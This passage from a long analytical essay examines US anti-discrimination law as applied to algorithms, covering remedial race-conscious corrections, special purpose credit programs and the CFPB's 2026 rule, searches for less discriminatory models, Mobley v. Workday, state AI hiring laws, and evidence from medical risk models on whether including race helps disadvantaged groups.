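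The Supreme Court struck the rule down. Most residents are not building contractors, so the comparison with the population proved very little. The city needed to know how many qualified minority-owned firms there were and how often they lost work because of discrimination. It had also included Eskimos and Aleuts among the groups it favoured, with no evidence that anyone in Richmond had discriminated against them, and it had not considered race-neutral ways of helping small firms. But the Court said that a city that could identify discrimination in its local building trade might act even if it had been only a "passive participant" whose money supported the discriminatory firms.

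Ho and Xiang think the government contracting cases suit algorithms better than the college cases do. When they wrote, universities could still consider race for the sake of diversity, but only by assessing each applicant individually and without fixed weights, and a model needs fixed weights. Governments have used explicit numbers in awarding contracts, and some have let minority-owned firms win with higher bids. A federal appeals court struck down one such program at the Defense Department because the studies behind it were weak, but it did not hold that such price adjustments are always forbidden. A government must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it needs to act, and the size of the remedy has to match the evidence.

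### Measuring how much of a disparity comes from bias

Engineers who correct a model usually have to choose the size of the correction themselves. Ho and Xiang would tie it to the discrimination for which the organisation is responsible. *Big Data Affirmative Action* similarly proposes an algorithm that measures the discriminatory harm in human decisions, such as women's lower pay, and removes exactly that much.

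The company whose managers favored group A when assigning sales territories shows how this could work. Suppose first-year sales average 110 in group A and 90 in group B. By comparing similar employees in different territories, analysts estimate that a good territory adds 30 to anyone's sales. Managers gave good territories to 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so territories account for 30 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 12 points of the 20-point gap. On Ho and Xiang's approach, the company has evidence for a correction of 12 points but not yet for the other 8, which might come from differences in experience or from bias that nobody has measured.

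The figure of 12 depends on what the analysts hold constant. If managers partly followed seniority, the gap among equally senior employees might be 25 percentage points instead of 40, and the territories would then explain only 7.5 points. A lawyer for group B could answer that its members have less seniority because the company used to refuse to hire them. Nobody can settle this from the sales records. Bent makes the same point about a recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" and that Amazon later abandoned. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and the data alone could not show whether women had stayed away by preference or because they expected discrimination.

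Measuring bias can also weaken the case for a correction. Ho and Xiang discuss *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed separate risk models for men and women because women reoffend less often in the data. If courts have been more lenient with women than with men who did the same things, some of that difference is bias in women's favour, and a separate model for women would preserve it.

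Once the company knows what a good territory is worth, it can correct the target without using anyone's group, a difficulty that Ho and Xiang do not fully resolve. Richmond lost partly because it had ignored race-neutral options, so the measurement that proves the bias may also prove that a racial correction is unnecessary. The defence is more useful where the error depends on the group itself, as when supervisors rate group B too harshly.

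Even there, the company could discard the ratings. Ho and Xiang would answer that a model blind to the trait is often both less accurate and less fair than one that uses it, so it is rarely the least restrictive option. This is an unusual reading of narrow tailoring, since judges may accept some loss of accuracy to reduce the use of race.

Another problem is that this justification depends on the institution's responsibility for the bias it corrects. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology firm whose model counts how many optional computer science courses each applicant took. Minority students took fewer because they felt unwelcome, so the number is a poor predictor of how well they will do the job. The model would predict better if it gave the courses less weight for those students, but the firm is not responsible for the bias because it did not run the colleges. A public agency that trains its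 hiring model on a private company's records has the same problem, because it did not create the bias in those records. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that much bias would go uncorrected for this reason, and they hope that courts will interpret "passive participant" broadly.

### What has survived since 2020

*Students for Fair Admissions* ended the diversity justification but still allowed remedies for identified, unlawful discrimination. Ho and Xiang relied on this remedial justification, which has held up better but is narrow. They had suggested that Michigan might justify its 20 points by showing that preferences for the children of graduates put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. That argument would probably fail now, because such preferences are not generally illegal. A city would have a better case if it proved that its own managers had marked down Black employees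 because of race, although proving this could also expose it to lawsuits from those employees.

The Supreme Court has not overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*, so lower courts must still follow them in cases about affirmative action by employers. The current justices might not, because *Weber* put the purpose of Title VII ahead of its literal words, and the Court relied on the words in *Bostock*. If a majority adopted Justice Gorsuch's view that Title VII means the same as Title VI, the rule that ended racial preferences in admissions would also apply to hiring.

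The EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines, along with a related section of its compliance manual, and announced the decision the next day. In the guidelines, it had told employers to analyse their own practices, find a reasonable basis for acting and then take reasonable action. A company does roughly this when it measures the bias in its data before correcting a model. According to Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, the agency said that the guidelines conflict with *Ames*. That argument is weak because *Ames* did not involve an affirmative action plan.

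The withdrawal does not reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out, but it does remove a defence for employers. Title VII protects an employer who relied in good faith on the EEOC's written guidance, even if the guidance turns out to be wrong. DirectEmployers (2026) explains that employers can no longer use this defence for anything they do after the rescission. A company that adjusts its hiring model today must therefore take the risk of relying on two old precedents without the agency's support.

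### Special purpose credit programs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. In 1976 Congress added an exception that lets a lender turn people away from a "special purpose credit program" because they are outside the group it serves. Governments can authorise such programs for economically disadvantaged people, and non-profit organisations can run them for their members or for disadvantaged people. A for-profit lender can run one "to meet special social needs" if it follows standards set by regulation. Credit unions founded by feminists and a city scheme for minority-owned businesses already existed, and Congress wanted such efforts to continue.

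An ordinary credit-scoring model may use age in limited ways but may not use any other protected trait as an input. A special purpose program let a bank consider such a trait separately when deciding who was eligible. For example, a bank that normally required a score of 660 might find that many Black applicants with scores of 640 would repay but could not get loans. It could write a plan that named the group, cited evidence of the need and offered loans to Black applicants with scores of 640 or more. To establish the need under the old regulation, the bank had to show only that the group probably would not get such credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms.

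The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these regulations, changed them on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Under *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a credit program. It may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but it must explain why a program that didn't use the trait would not work. It also needs evidence, for each borrower, that the person would otherwise be refused such credit because of that trait. Consumer groups objected that no bank will agree to this, since it would be admitting that it otherwise breaks the law. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, says the change practically eliminates for-profit programs.

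The CFPB started from a 1976 congressional report, which described the exception as meant for people who "would effectively be denied credit" without it. The agency found no evidence of any credit market where this still happens because of race or sex, and pointed out that the Act forbids lenders to refuse people on those grounds. But Congress created the exception in the same law that banned racial discrimination in lending, so if the ban made racial programs unnecessary, they were unnecessary from the start. A stronger argument is that 50 years of enforcement have changed the market, though commenters responded with studies of continuing disparities. The CFPB also cited *Students for Fair Admissions* but declined to decide whether the exception is unconstitutional. A private bank's choice of customers is not government action, so the Constitution would apply only to the law that permits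 the choice.

It is hard to know how much lending is at stake. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), which opposes the rule, credits special purpose programs with helping tens of thousands of families and generating $17.2 billion in economic activity, but those figures do not separate for-profit programs from the rest. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the law on government and non-profit programs has not changed, although federal agencies have withdrawn a 2022 statement that encouraged lenders to offer special purpose programs. *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB has also revoked its advice on how to set them up.

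The bank in the example could still lower its cut-off to 640 for everyone in a particular neighbourhood. The CFPB confirmed that programs based on place or income are lawful if they are open to all and the criteria are not proxies for a protected trait. But its new commentary treats a neutral criterion as discrimination if the criterion works as a proxy and the lender chose it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by that trait. A bank that picked the neighbourhood because most of its residents are Black could therefore be found to discriminate. So could a bank that trained its model with a penalty for racial gaps, if the model learned to use neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

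### The lawsuits over the new rule

Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the rule, which also removes the effects test from lending regulation. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first case in Washington, D.C., in May. One of its fellow plaintiffs is SolasAI, which makes software for finding and reducing bias in algorithms. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its powers and failed to follow the required procedures. Orrick (2026) reports the further argument that the agency's acting director was never lawfully in office, because the law on temporary appointments does not apply when the president has fired the previous director.

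The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, so lenders have had to follow it since July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and expects an appeal whichever side wins. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

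Congress told the regulator to set standards for for-profit special purpose programs. Critics argue that this does not include setting standards no lender can meet, but the CFPB can reply that Congress did not say which traits the programs may use. Defeating the ban on using race and sex would not be enough for the plaintiffs. The CFPB wrote the rule so that if a court strikes down the ban, the requirement for evidence about each borrower will also apply to programs based on race and sex.

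## The view that disparate impact law can do the work

Some lawyers and computer scientists start from what disparate impact law already requires, rather than from what an organisation may do with a protected trait. An employer whose practice predicts well can still lose at the last step of the Title VII test if he refuses an equally useful practice that does less harm. Applied to algorithms, this rule should push firms toward less harmful models that are just as accurate. Disadvantaged groups would then get much of what Kleinberg and colleagues hoped for, and courts would not need a third category.

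### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

The argument depends on the existence of less discriminatory models that are equally accurate. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) say in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such models almost always exist, because different models can usually make the same number of mistakes but about different people. Computer scientists call this "model multiplicity".

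Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. A model that is right about eight of the ten is 80% accurate, and there are 45 ways to choose the two it gets wrong. If it rejects two women who would repay, it approves three men (60%) and one woman (20%). If it instead rejects one man and one woman who would repay, it approves two of each (40%).

A lender can't pick any of the 45, because two applicants with the same file have to get the same answer. Black and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to models that fall short of the best prediction the inputs allow. They add that models in lending and hiring often have high error rates, which leaves room to change which applicants the errors affect. This is only partly right, because a model may have a high error rate when nobody could predict the outcome, such as a stranger's sales from a CV. But when outcomes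 are that hard to predict, applicants near the cut-off are almost interchangeable. If a company replaces applicants who have a 51% chance of success with applicants who have a 49% chance, it loses on average one good hire in every fifty swaps. How much room there is therefore depends on whether "equally accurate" means identical or just very close.

### How a search runs

A developer normally builds many versions of a model, trying different inputs, ways of filling in missing entries and training settings, and keeps the most accurate. To search for a less discriminatory version, she also calculates each version's selection rates by group. She discards the versions whose accuracy falls too far below the best, then picks the remaining version with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. This is use 3 on the earlier list, choosing between models by their group results.

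The main real-world example in Black and colleagues' paper is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to underwrite loans and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. The monitor then looked for alternatives by testing subsets of the model's inputs and adjusting the training settings, and judged each one by Upstart's own performance measure, allowing for the uncertainty in that measure. Black and colleagues report that the monitor found models with less disparity and comparable performance without exploring the whole development process.

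Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried a cruder method on Adult, a standard research dataset. They trained the same type of model up to 100 times, each time on a different random sample of the training records, and kept the version with the smallest gap on a separate set of records. They repeated this procedure 2,000 times. The more versions they trained, the smaller the average gap became on new records, with no loss of usefulness. But they also became less likely to have picked the version with the smallest gap on new records. A company could therefore search in good faith and still pass over a model that a plaintiff finds later.

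Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) search for alternatives more directly in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, they use a mixed-integer program, a kind of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, to look for a linear scoring formula that reduces disparity while keeping the rates of wrongly approved and wrongly rejected applicants within limits. This kind of method can also prove that no better linear formula exists for the data, which random retraining cannot do, but the proof doesn't cover other types of model or future applicants. Because the method includes the disparity in the training itself, it is legally closer to use 4 than to use 3.

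A search can also be too narrow. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) criticises the habit of testing many variations within one family of models, which can take a lot of computing power and expertise, and recommends comparing different families as well. A developer also has to decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which she continues until she can show that further searching would probably gain little.

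### How far a search can go

A company may reply that some gap is inevitable because the groups really differ in the outcome it cares about. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

*U* = TPR − *λ* × FPR,

where TPR is the share of suitable people it selects, FPR is the share of unsuitable people it selects, and *λ* is the weight given to the second kind of mistake. A perfect model has a *U* of 1, and if group 1 has a larger share of suitable people than group 2, it has to select more of group 1. Equal selection rates are still possible for any usefulness up to

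*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of each group who are suitable.

Suppose 40% of the sales company's 600 applicants from group A would sell well, and 30% of its 400 from group B. That makes 360 suitable applicants and 640 unsuitable ones. If *λ* is 1, *U*\* is 1 − 0.625 × 0.1, or about 0.94. The company would reach it by hiring everyone suitable plus 40 more people from group B, which would be 40% of each group. If it had only 360 places, it could hire 36% of each group and still reach about 0.90. A more realistic model, which selects 70% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others, scores 0.5.

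So different base rates alone don't force an ordinary, imprecise model to have a gap. But the calculation assumes that the designer can look up who is suitable before choosing. A company that has only CVs may be unable to build a model without a gap, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge.

They also prove that finding out whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weak excuse for not searching, because a company that knew the true odds for every kind of applicant could efficiently get as close as it liked to the smallest possible gap. That would be close enough if the law counts only significant improvements.

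Proving in court that one model is better than another is harder. A plaintiff could write a rule that recognises individual past applicants, approving everyone who repaid in the lender's old records and the same share of each group among recent applicants. The rule would have perfect accuracy and no disparity on this data, but it would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court cannot rely on measured results alone and has to ask whether the rival model can reasonably be expected to match the original's accuracy on new people with a significantly smaller disparity. The judge should be suspicious of a very complicated rival model.

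Another difficulty is that two models may look the same before launch, so the company picks one arbitrarily and then learns from its actual applicants that the other would have had a smaller gap. A judge in a disparate impact case often has to decide both whether the company did something wrong and which model it should use from now on. Laufer and colleagues would answer the first question using only the data the company had at the time, but the later data are also relevant to the second.

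### Who has to search, and how good the alternative must be

On the usual reading of Title VII, the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues want the employer to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for one before using the model. The employer already has the data and the staff, and it compares models anyway. They also argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if the employer could easily have found an equally accurate and less harmful one.

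There is some precedent for requiring employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. A federal appeals court did so in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, soon after *Griggs*. In 1975 the Supreme Court made showing an alternative a separate step for the plaintiff, although some courts kept asking employers about alternatives. In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove*, but the law on that day was unclear. But the statute requires the complaining party to demonstrate an alternative, so a court might well decline to shift that burden to the employer.

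Courts also disagree about how good the alternative must be. Some require an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. But under the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion, an employer wins whenever the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

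The standard affects what firms do even when nobody is suing them. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), staff at lenders said that unclear rules led some firms to search widely and others to do the bare minimum. One said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. Some firms refuse to accept any loss of accuracy, which rules out even swapping a 51% applicant for a 49% one. A firm can therefore search on terms that leave little chance of finding anything.

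### Whether the doctrine suits algorithms

The best-known doubts about this view are older than the research on searching. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that an algorithm can reproduce past discrimination and still pass the business necessity test, because passing mostly depends on whether a practice predicts something relevant to the job, and these models are built to predict. For similar reasons, Pauline Kim called the doctrine "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). If a correlation with job performance is enough to justify a model, then a model made up of such correlations is justified more or less automatically.

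Barocas and Kim also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Black and colleagues. The duty to search partly answers their own earlier objection, because a model that predicts well can still be unnecessary if another predicts equally well.

Michael Selmi (2021), in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, thinks that algorithms are easier to challenge than people. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, agree. (This Kim is Yunsieg Kim, not Pauline Kim.) A manager's judgement of a CV may depend on how tired he is, while an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone. A language model's output is somewhat random, but its overall pattern is stable. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which researchers had prominent language models evaluate about 361,000 CVs and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

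An algorithm also gives the plaintiff a specific practice to challenge. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made separate decisions and the women could not point to a common practice. Kim and Eisler think a centralised model solves this problem. To the complaint that algorithms are black boxes, they argue that people are too, and that disparate impact law deals with results. The plaintiff can run the model on a set of applicants and count how many it selects from each group.

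All this makes it easier to prove a disparity, but Barocas and Selbst worried mainly about the employer's justification. Kim and Eisler expect employers who can't explain their models to struggle to justify using them. Such employers will struggle if judges ask why each input matters, but much less if judges accept evidence that the scores predict performance.

Defenders of this view also have to explain why so few plaintiffs have won. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result, not the selection rates for each group. In the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which ended in a $365,000 settlement in 2023, the software rejected people outright because of their age, so the case didn't need the statistical methods that Kim and Eisler recommend. They propose sending fictitious applications to test algorithms, requiring companies to report results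 by group, and giving regulators a right to audit those results. They present these measures as a way to make existing law work, but compulsory reports and audit rights would need at least new rules.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important current case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. Workday was not the employer, but its customers had allegedly delegated some of the work of rejecting applicants to its software.

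Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). One of the tools at issue compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that its customers use such tools in different ways. Lin, who was judging allegations rather than evidence at that stage, answered that Mobley had alleged a "unified policy". She said that whether the system disadvantages older people has the same answer for everyone, however much weight each employer gives its scores.

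*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action. By their figures, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Most applications fail whatever the software does, so even a long run of rejections proves little without rejection rates for each group.

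According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replied on 10 November by opposing the class action and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. If Lin accepts these arguments, the case will look more like *Dukes*, and the advantage that Kim and Eisler see in algorithms will be smaller for software that thousands of employers configure.

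Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people also get rejected without the software, but not whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at employers with the features on than at those without. Properly comparing the two groups on this point could provide very useful evidence for either side.

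The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software has a disparate impact. Only the race and sex claims could directly test the duty to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The age claim will not test it, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend an age disparity by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful method was available.

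### The need for data on the trait

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data he received contain no ages. A company searching for a fairer model would have the same problem, because it can't compare selection rates by group without knowing or estimating each applicant's group. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and they misclassify some people.

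The argument is somewhat circular, because disparate impact law can lead back to the dispute about trait-aware algorithms that it seems to avoid. The final model can be blind to the trait, but finding the less harmful model requires measuring results by group (use 1), and a company that adopts it because it is less harmful is choosing by group results (use 3). On the strictest reading of *Ricci*, that choice could itself be disparate treatment, so a company might be liable both for refusing the model and for choosing it.

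The "strong basis in evidence" defence in *Ricci* partly protects an employer that switches models to reduce a disparity. If a search finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, that result is some of the evidence the employer needs to justify the switch.

### Whether a disparate benefit could be a defence

Suppose the managers at the company with 1,000 applicants used to select 20% of group A and 8% of group B, and its new screener selects 30% and 18%. Group B's selection rate has more than doubled, rising from 40% to 60% of group A's. This is a disparate benefit in the sense Kleinberg and colleagues intended, at least when gains are measured relative to each group's starting rate.

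A rejected applicant from group B can still sue, because the ratio of the groups' selection rates is below 0.8 and the law compares the two groups under the current practice, not the current practice with the old one. She can win if she shows that the company refused the second formula, which has the same error and selects 27% of group A and 22.5% of group B. The company can cite the improvement as evidence that returning to its managers' decisions would be worse, but her claim is that it should have adopted the second formula.

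The company might argue more broadly that group B does well overall. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required state employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with nearly 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. By five votes to four, the Court held that this favourable "bottom line" was no defence. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting other Black employees did not help those the test had excluded.

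After *Teal*, an employer can't excuse a screening algorithm that rejects too many people from group B by having recruiters favour the group B applicants who get through. *Teal* matters less if the algorithm makes the whole decision. Suppose one input lowers group B's scores on average, another raises them, and the final selection rates are equal. No single input excludes anyone, and a court may treat inseparable parts of a process as one practice. But if the software automatically rejects everyone with an employment gap, that rule is a barrier much like the written test in *Teal*.

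Some disparate benefits go to people who never apply for the job. Residents benefit if a police department hires officers who are less likely to abuse them, and that benefit may help show that the department's hiring test is job-related. But it doesn't compensate an applicant whom the test wrongly excluded, or excuse the department for refusing an equally effective test with less disparity.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

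Since April 2025 the federal government has withdrawn almost completely from disparate impact law. In Executive Order 14281, President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to give enforcement low priority. Apart from the 9 June opinion on Title VII, the main changes since then are as follows.

| Date | Change | What private plaintiffs can still do |
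|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its grants | Sue for intentional discrimination, as before |
| 12 June 2026 | A federal legal opinion addresses disparate impact in credit law | Ask a court to disagree |
| July 2026 | The CFPB's removal of the effects test from its lending rules takes effect | Argue that the credit statute itself covers disparate impact |
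| July 2026 | The Education Department repeals its disparate impact rules | Sue for intentional discrimination, as before |
| October 2026 | The Uniform Guidelines on employee selection go forward for rescission | Sue under Title VII with the same statistics |

The withdrawal matters most where only an agency could act. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the disparate impact rules attached to federal grants. Those rules once let the federal government investigate large racial disparities in an algorithm used by a police department or court that took Justice Department money, but they no longer do.

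In employment, by contrast, the claim is in the statute. A rejected applicant must still complain to the EEOC first, but she can sue even if the agency drops her complaint. She would then lose the agency's investigators and its power to demand records, a serious loss if, as Kim and Eisler believe, information is the main obstacle. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should look for less harmful alternatives when they validate a test. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove one of the few federal documents that support the duty Black and colleagues propose.

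Housing claims rest on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A non-profit in Dallas complained that the state gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it required "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity. Kim and Eisler think an algorithm makes causation easier to prove because the plaintiff can rerun it with different inputs.

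Disparate impact claims are less certain in credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, and the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. A borrower harmed by a bank's car loan model therefore has a doubtful federal disparate impact claim, while a mortgage applicant can also use the Fair Housing Act.

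### State law

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. California's regulations on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. They also require employers to keep related records for four years. This is fairly close to the duty that Black and colleagues want, although it rewards a search without requiring one. California law may also protect people in other states. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin let applicants from other states pursue California claims because Workday has its headquarters in California, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

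New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate impact claims work under its discrimination law, including claims about automated tools. An Illinois statute in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 to leave time for revisions, so the 2024 text may not be the version that applies.

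The federal government has also tried to limit state law. Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. In December 2025 another order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the government needs an act of Congress or a court ruling to override one.

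Such a ruling would be hard to get in employment cases, because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government would probably have to use Gaiser's argument about pressure on employers against the states. A state could reply that an employer who adopts an equally accurate, trait-blind model has not discriminated against anyone.

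## Whether giving an algorithm the trait helps disadvantaged groups

A search for a less discriminatory model usually produces a screener that never receives anyone's race or sex. Kleinberg and colleagues think such a screener often serves disadvantaged groups worse than one that receives this information, but their college simulation tested this with only 469 Black students. Other researchers have used much larger samples of patients and offenders, and found that whether the trait helps depends on what the algorithm predicts and what happens to people with high scores.

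Including a trait can improve an algorithm's predictions when the same input means different things in different groups. For example, if managers are biased against women, a low rating is weaker evidence of poor performance for a woman than for a man. The trait can also help when one group's records are worse, because a blank entry is then less informative for that group, or when two groups differ in risk for reasons the other inputs don't capture.

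A more accurate prediction can help or harm the people it describes, depending on whether the blind model scored them too high or too low and on what a high score leads to.

| Error of the blind model | If a high score brings help | If a high score brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Understates the group's risk | Adding the trait gets the group more help | Adding the trait gets the group more penalties |
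| Overstates the group's risk | Adding the trait gets the group less help | Adding the trait spares the group some penalties |

The table assumes that the algorithm has the right target. The health algorithm predicted costs instead of illness, so giving it each patient's race could only have helped it predict costs better. In the sales example with understated records, adding sex as an input left the women with no places.

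### Diabetes screening

American guidelines from 2021 recommend diabetes screening for people aged 35 to 70 with a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 25 or more. Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, used a national health survey of 19,335 adults to compare different groups' risk at that threshold. At age 35 and a BMI of 25, about 1.4% of white Americans have diabetes, compared with 3.0% of Hispanic, 3.5% of Black and 3.8% of Asian Americans. To screen everyone at the same risk, doctors would have to start at a BMI of about 20 for Asian patients, 18.5 for Hispanic patients and below 18.5 for Black patients, though these estimates are uncertain by several points.

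The policy is closer to using race as an input (use 5) than to setting separate cut-offs by group (use 6), though it resembles the latter. The cut-off for risk is the same for everyone, and race only changes the risk that a given BMI implies.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, compared models with and without race on about 18,000 people from the same survey. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% under the race-blind model, about 2% had diabetes. For White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, the actual risk was just under 1.5%. These errors remained when the researchers gave the race-blind model ten more facts about each person, including family history, income and health insurance.

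Patients benefit from screening if their risk is above roughly 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, calculate that with a model blind to race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have a test whose expected benefit did not justify it. So far this strongly supports Kleinberg and colleagues, and screening one patient does not take a place from another.

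The benefit is nevertheless small. Coots and colleagues suppose that a test costs a patient $100 in money and time, and that finding a case is worth 70 times as much. Testing is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. An Asian patient with a real risk of 2% whom the blind model puts at 1.15% would miss a test worth $140 on average, a loss of $40 after subtracting the test's cost. A white patient with a real risk of 1.3% loses $9 by having the test. Errors like these mostly affect people near the threshold, for whom the test makes little difference. Averaged over everyone in the group, adding race to the model is worth $7.77 to an Asian patient and $1.60 to a white one, but only about five cents to a Hispanic patient and four cents to a Black one.

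The two studies start from different policies, which probably explains why Black patients gain so little even though Aggarwal and colleagues found such a large difference in their risk. The guideline leaves out thinner Black adults whose risk is well above 1.5%. A blind model with a 1.5% threshold already recommends a test for most of them, and 97% of Black patients get the same recommendation from it as from the race-aware model. Replacing the guideline with a blind risk score could give Black patients most of what they would gain from BMI cut-offs by race.

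### When places are scarce

The same pattern appears in other diseases. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, examined models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Adding race left the recommendation unchanged for 98% of people in the heart disease model, 97% in the breast cancer model and 95% in the lung cancer model. For heart disease, the model without race provided 388 units of benefit per 10,000 people, and adding race provided 2 more, where one unit is the benefit of treating somebody who needs it.

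This comparison assumes the race-aware models are correct, so it can't show that they are. The researchers also made the blind versions by averaging each person's risk over the racial groups, whereas a designer would normally train a new model and look for inputs to replace race. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes such a change by heart specialists, whose new guidelines no longer require doctors to ask a patient's race before calculating the risk of heart disease.

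Including race in a risk model matters more when there is not enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. Suppose only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, the standard drugs for preventing heart disease. Coots and colleagues estimate that a race-aware model would then add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 from the race-blind model. With statins limited, people near the cut-off would clearly benefit from the drug, so they are no longer indifferent to whether they get it.

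Jobs and college places are nearly always scarce in this sense. Most applicants near the cut-off want the job very much, so the small gains in disease screening are weak evidence that the gains in hiring would be small too. But scarcity also means that a place given to one applicant is denied to another, so using the trait makes the most difference in the decisions where a rejected applicant has the strongest reason to sue.

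### Cancer records that are worse for one group

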